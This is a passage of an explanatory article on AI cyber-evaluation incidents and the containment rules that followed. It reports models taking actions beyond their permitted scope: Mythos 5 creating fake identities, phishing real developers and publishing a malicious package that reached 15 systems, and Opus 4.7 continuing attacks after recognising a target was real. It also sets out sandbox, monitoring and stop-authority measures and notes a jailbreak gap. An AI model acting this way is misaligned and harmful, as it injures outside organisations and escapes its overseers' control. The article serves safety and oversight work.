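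In a separate case, testers at the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the internet, so isolation would not have helped. According to The Record, the model created fake online identities, planted malicious code in a real software project and sent phishing emails to real developers.

### How the tests got out of control

The simplest cause of the Irregular incidents was an open network connection. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular. It had told its models that they had no internet access, and neither company noticed that they did. OpenAI attributes its models' internet access to a misconfiguration at Irregular.

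The instructions made matters worse because they didn't limit where the models could look for the hidden data and described the environment as a simulation. A model that reached a real company could therefore treat it as a realistic part of the exercise. Nobody watched the runs closely enough to intervene, and Anthropic didn't find the earliest incidents, from April, until about three months later. The organisations Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed the incidents either.

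Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it had believed the company name was fictional and that the match with a real domain resulted from human oversight. CTech reports that the firm claims all the disclosures stem from the same underlying issue in a single test scenario.

That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the three incidents came from a different scenario. The matching name explains only the attacks by Opus 4.7, not the malicious package, which Mythos 5 could publish because the network was open. Checking every fictional name is sensible, but it would not have protected the 15 systems.

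Outside experts were unimpressed by the explanation, and one called the post "full of excuses". The firm had said it had no evidence of a breach at any customer. Another expert told The Record that this could mislead readers, because the customers were the AI companies and the victims were other organisations.

At the end of July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, but its explanation changed during August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives more weight to the models' behaviour, which it describes as motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task. The later view is more convincing, because Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that a system was real. That behaviour also means organisers can't count on the model to stop itself when the isolation fails.

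Six bad runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, which sounds negligible. But organisers repeat these tests thousands of times. If every run had that chance of going wrong independently, the chance of at least one incident in 10,000 runs would be

1 − (1 − 6/141,006)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.35

The real figure is probably lower, because four of the six runs shared a scenario and were likely to fail together. Even so, a review that samples a few hundred records could easily miss a fault this rare, and Anthropic says it had generally reviewed only a sample after the tests were over.

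### The halt and the new conditions

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began the review. Internal tests resumed fairly soon, but external tests remained suspended for "several weeks", according to Reuters. Anthropic announced on 31 August that the external tests had restarted. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company had also paused some of its riskier training.

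Organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards now have to commit to a set of practices. By default, they must run the test in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model, and they must verify this before every evaluation. They should keep the keys for accessing the model outside the sandbox, where the model can't take them.

Before starting, the testers should ask the model to look for weaknesses in the sandbox, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. They should also confirm that the task is possible. If somebody has switched off the target, the model is more likely to look elsewhere, which is roughly what happened in two of the three incidents.

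The prompt must specify which systems and actions are allowed. Anthropic wants boundaries written as instructions, such as telling the model not to use the internet, because a model falsely told that there is no internet can mistake a real target for part of the exercise. An automated monitor must follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model leaves the agreed scope, the monitor must alert a person and end the exercise.

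Irregular has argued that full testing of cyber abilities requires internet access, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. Anthropic allows such access as an exception if it and the tester can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope. Irregular's argument may hold for some attacks on live services, but malware tests should rarely need internet access. Even password-stealing malware can be tested by having it send fake passwords to a fake server on the same closed network.

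The new conditions don't apply to customers who use models with their safeguards on, such as Fable 5. This makes sense for ordinary users but leaves a gap for outside testers. If a tester's jailbreak works, the model may write and run malware much as it would with the safeguards off. Because that could happen as late as the last day of a campaign, the whole campaign needs the same isolation as a capability test. Developers should require containment for every agentic malware test, even when they expect the jailbreak to fail.

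### Dividing the duties

Anthropic's account of a misunderstanding suggests that each company thought the network was set up correctly and neither was responsible for verifying it. An agreement between a developer and a tester should assign every duty to a named person and have the other side check the most important ones. The division of duties below extends Anthropic's conditions to malware and fills in several points they leave open.

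| Duty | Developer | Tester |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | Set the standard and see proof that the environment meets it before granting access | Build the sandbox, test it before each run and keep the proof |
| Sample handling | Specify who may receive malicious code and through which channel | Store samples encrypted on isolated machines and delete them on an agreed date |
| Logging | Record the model's conversations and actions | Record network traffic and everything that ran in the sandbox |
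| Stop authority | Be able to cut off the model at any hour | Let anyone on duty end a run without asking first |
| Notification | Tell victims and the authorities, and check its other tests | Tell the developer at once, along with every other client that uses the same environment |

The tester should be responsible for isolation because it controls the machines. The developer still has to check it, since the developer supplies the model and knows best what it can do. Trying to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox would have exposed the open connection at Irregular in a few seconds.

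Malware samples can cause harm even when the sandbox contains the test, and even when the people handling them are professional analysts. The security company that ran Mythos 5's package, for example, was trying to detect malware. Testers should label malicious code clearly and send it only to recipients who expect it. They should also avoid uploading it to public scanning services without the developer's consent, because those services may share files with other companies.

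The developer and the tester both need to keep logs because each sees only part of a run. The developer's log would show that the model tried to publish a package, while the tester's network log would show whether the package left the test network. Longpre and colleagues would require a researcher who comes across other people's data to stop, report it and delete any copies. The logs let testers prove that they did this, which could matter if a victim sues.

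Even junior testers need the authority to stop a run. One who sees unexpected traffic at 3 a.m. may hesitate to abandon an expensive evaluation, and a short delay can matter, since the package on PyPI reached 15 systems in only an hour. The contract should state that nobody will lose pay for stopping a run that turns out to have been safe.

Anthropic identified its three incidents on Friday 24 July and notified Irregular and the affected organisations the following Monday, although it had not reached one of them by the end of that week. Three days is quick for a corporate disclosure but slow for a company whose stolen credentials may still work. The public did not learn which four developers were involved for about seven weeks, because each company disclosed its own case separately. A testing firm with several clients is often the only party that can see they share a problem, so its contracts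 should let it warn all of them, and the victims, without waiting for any client's approval.
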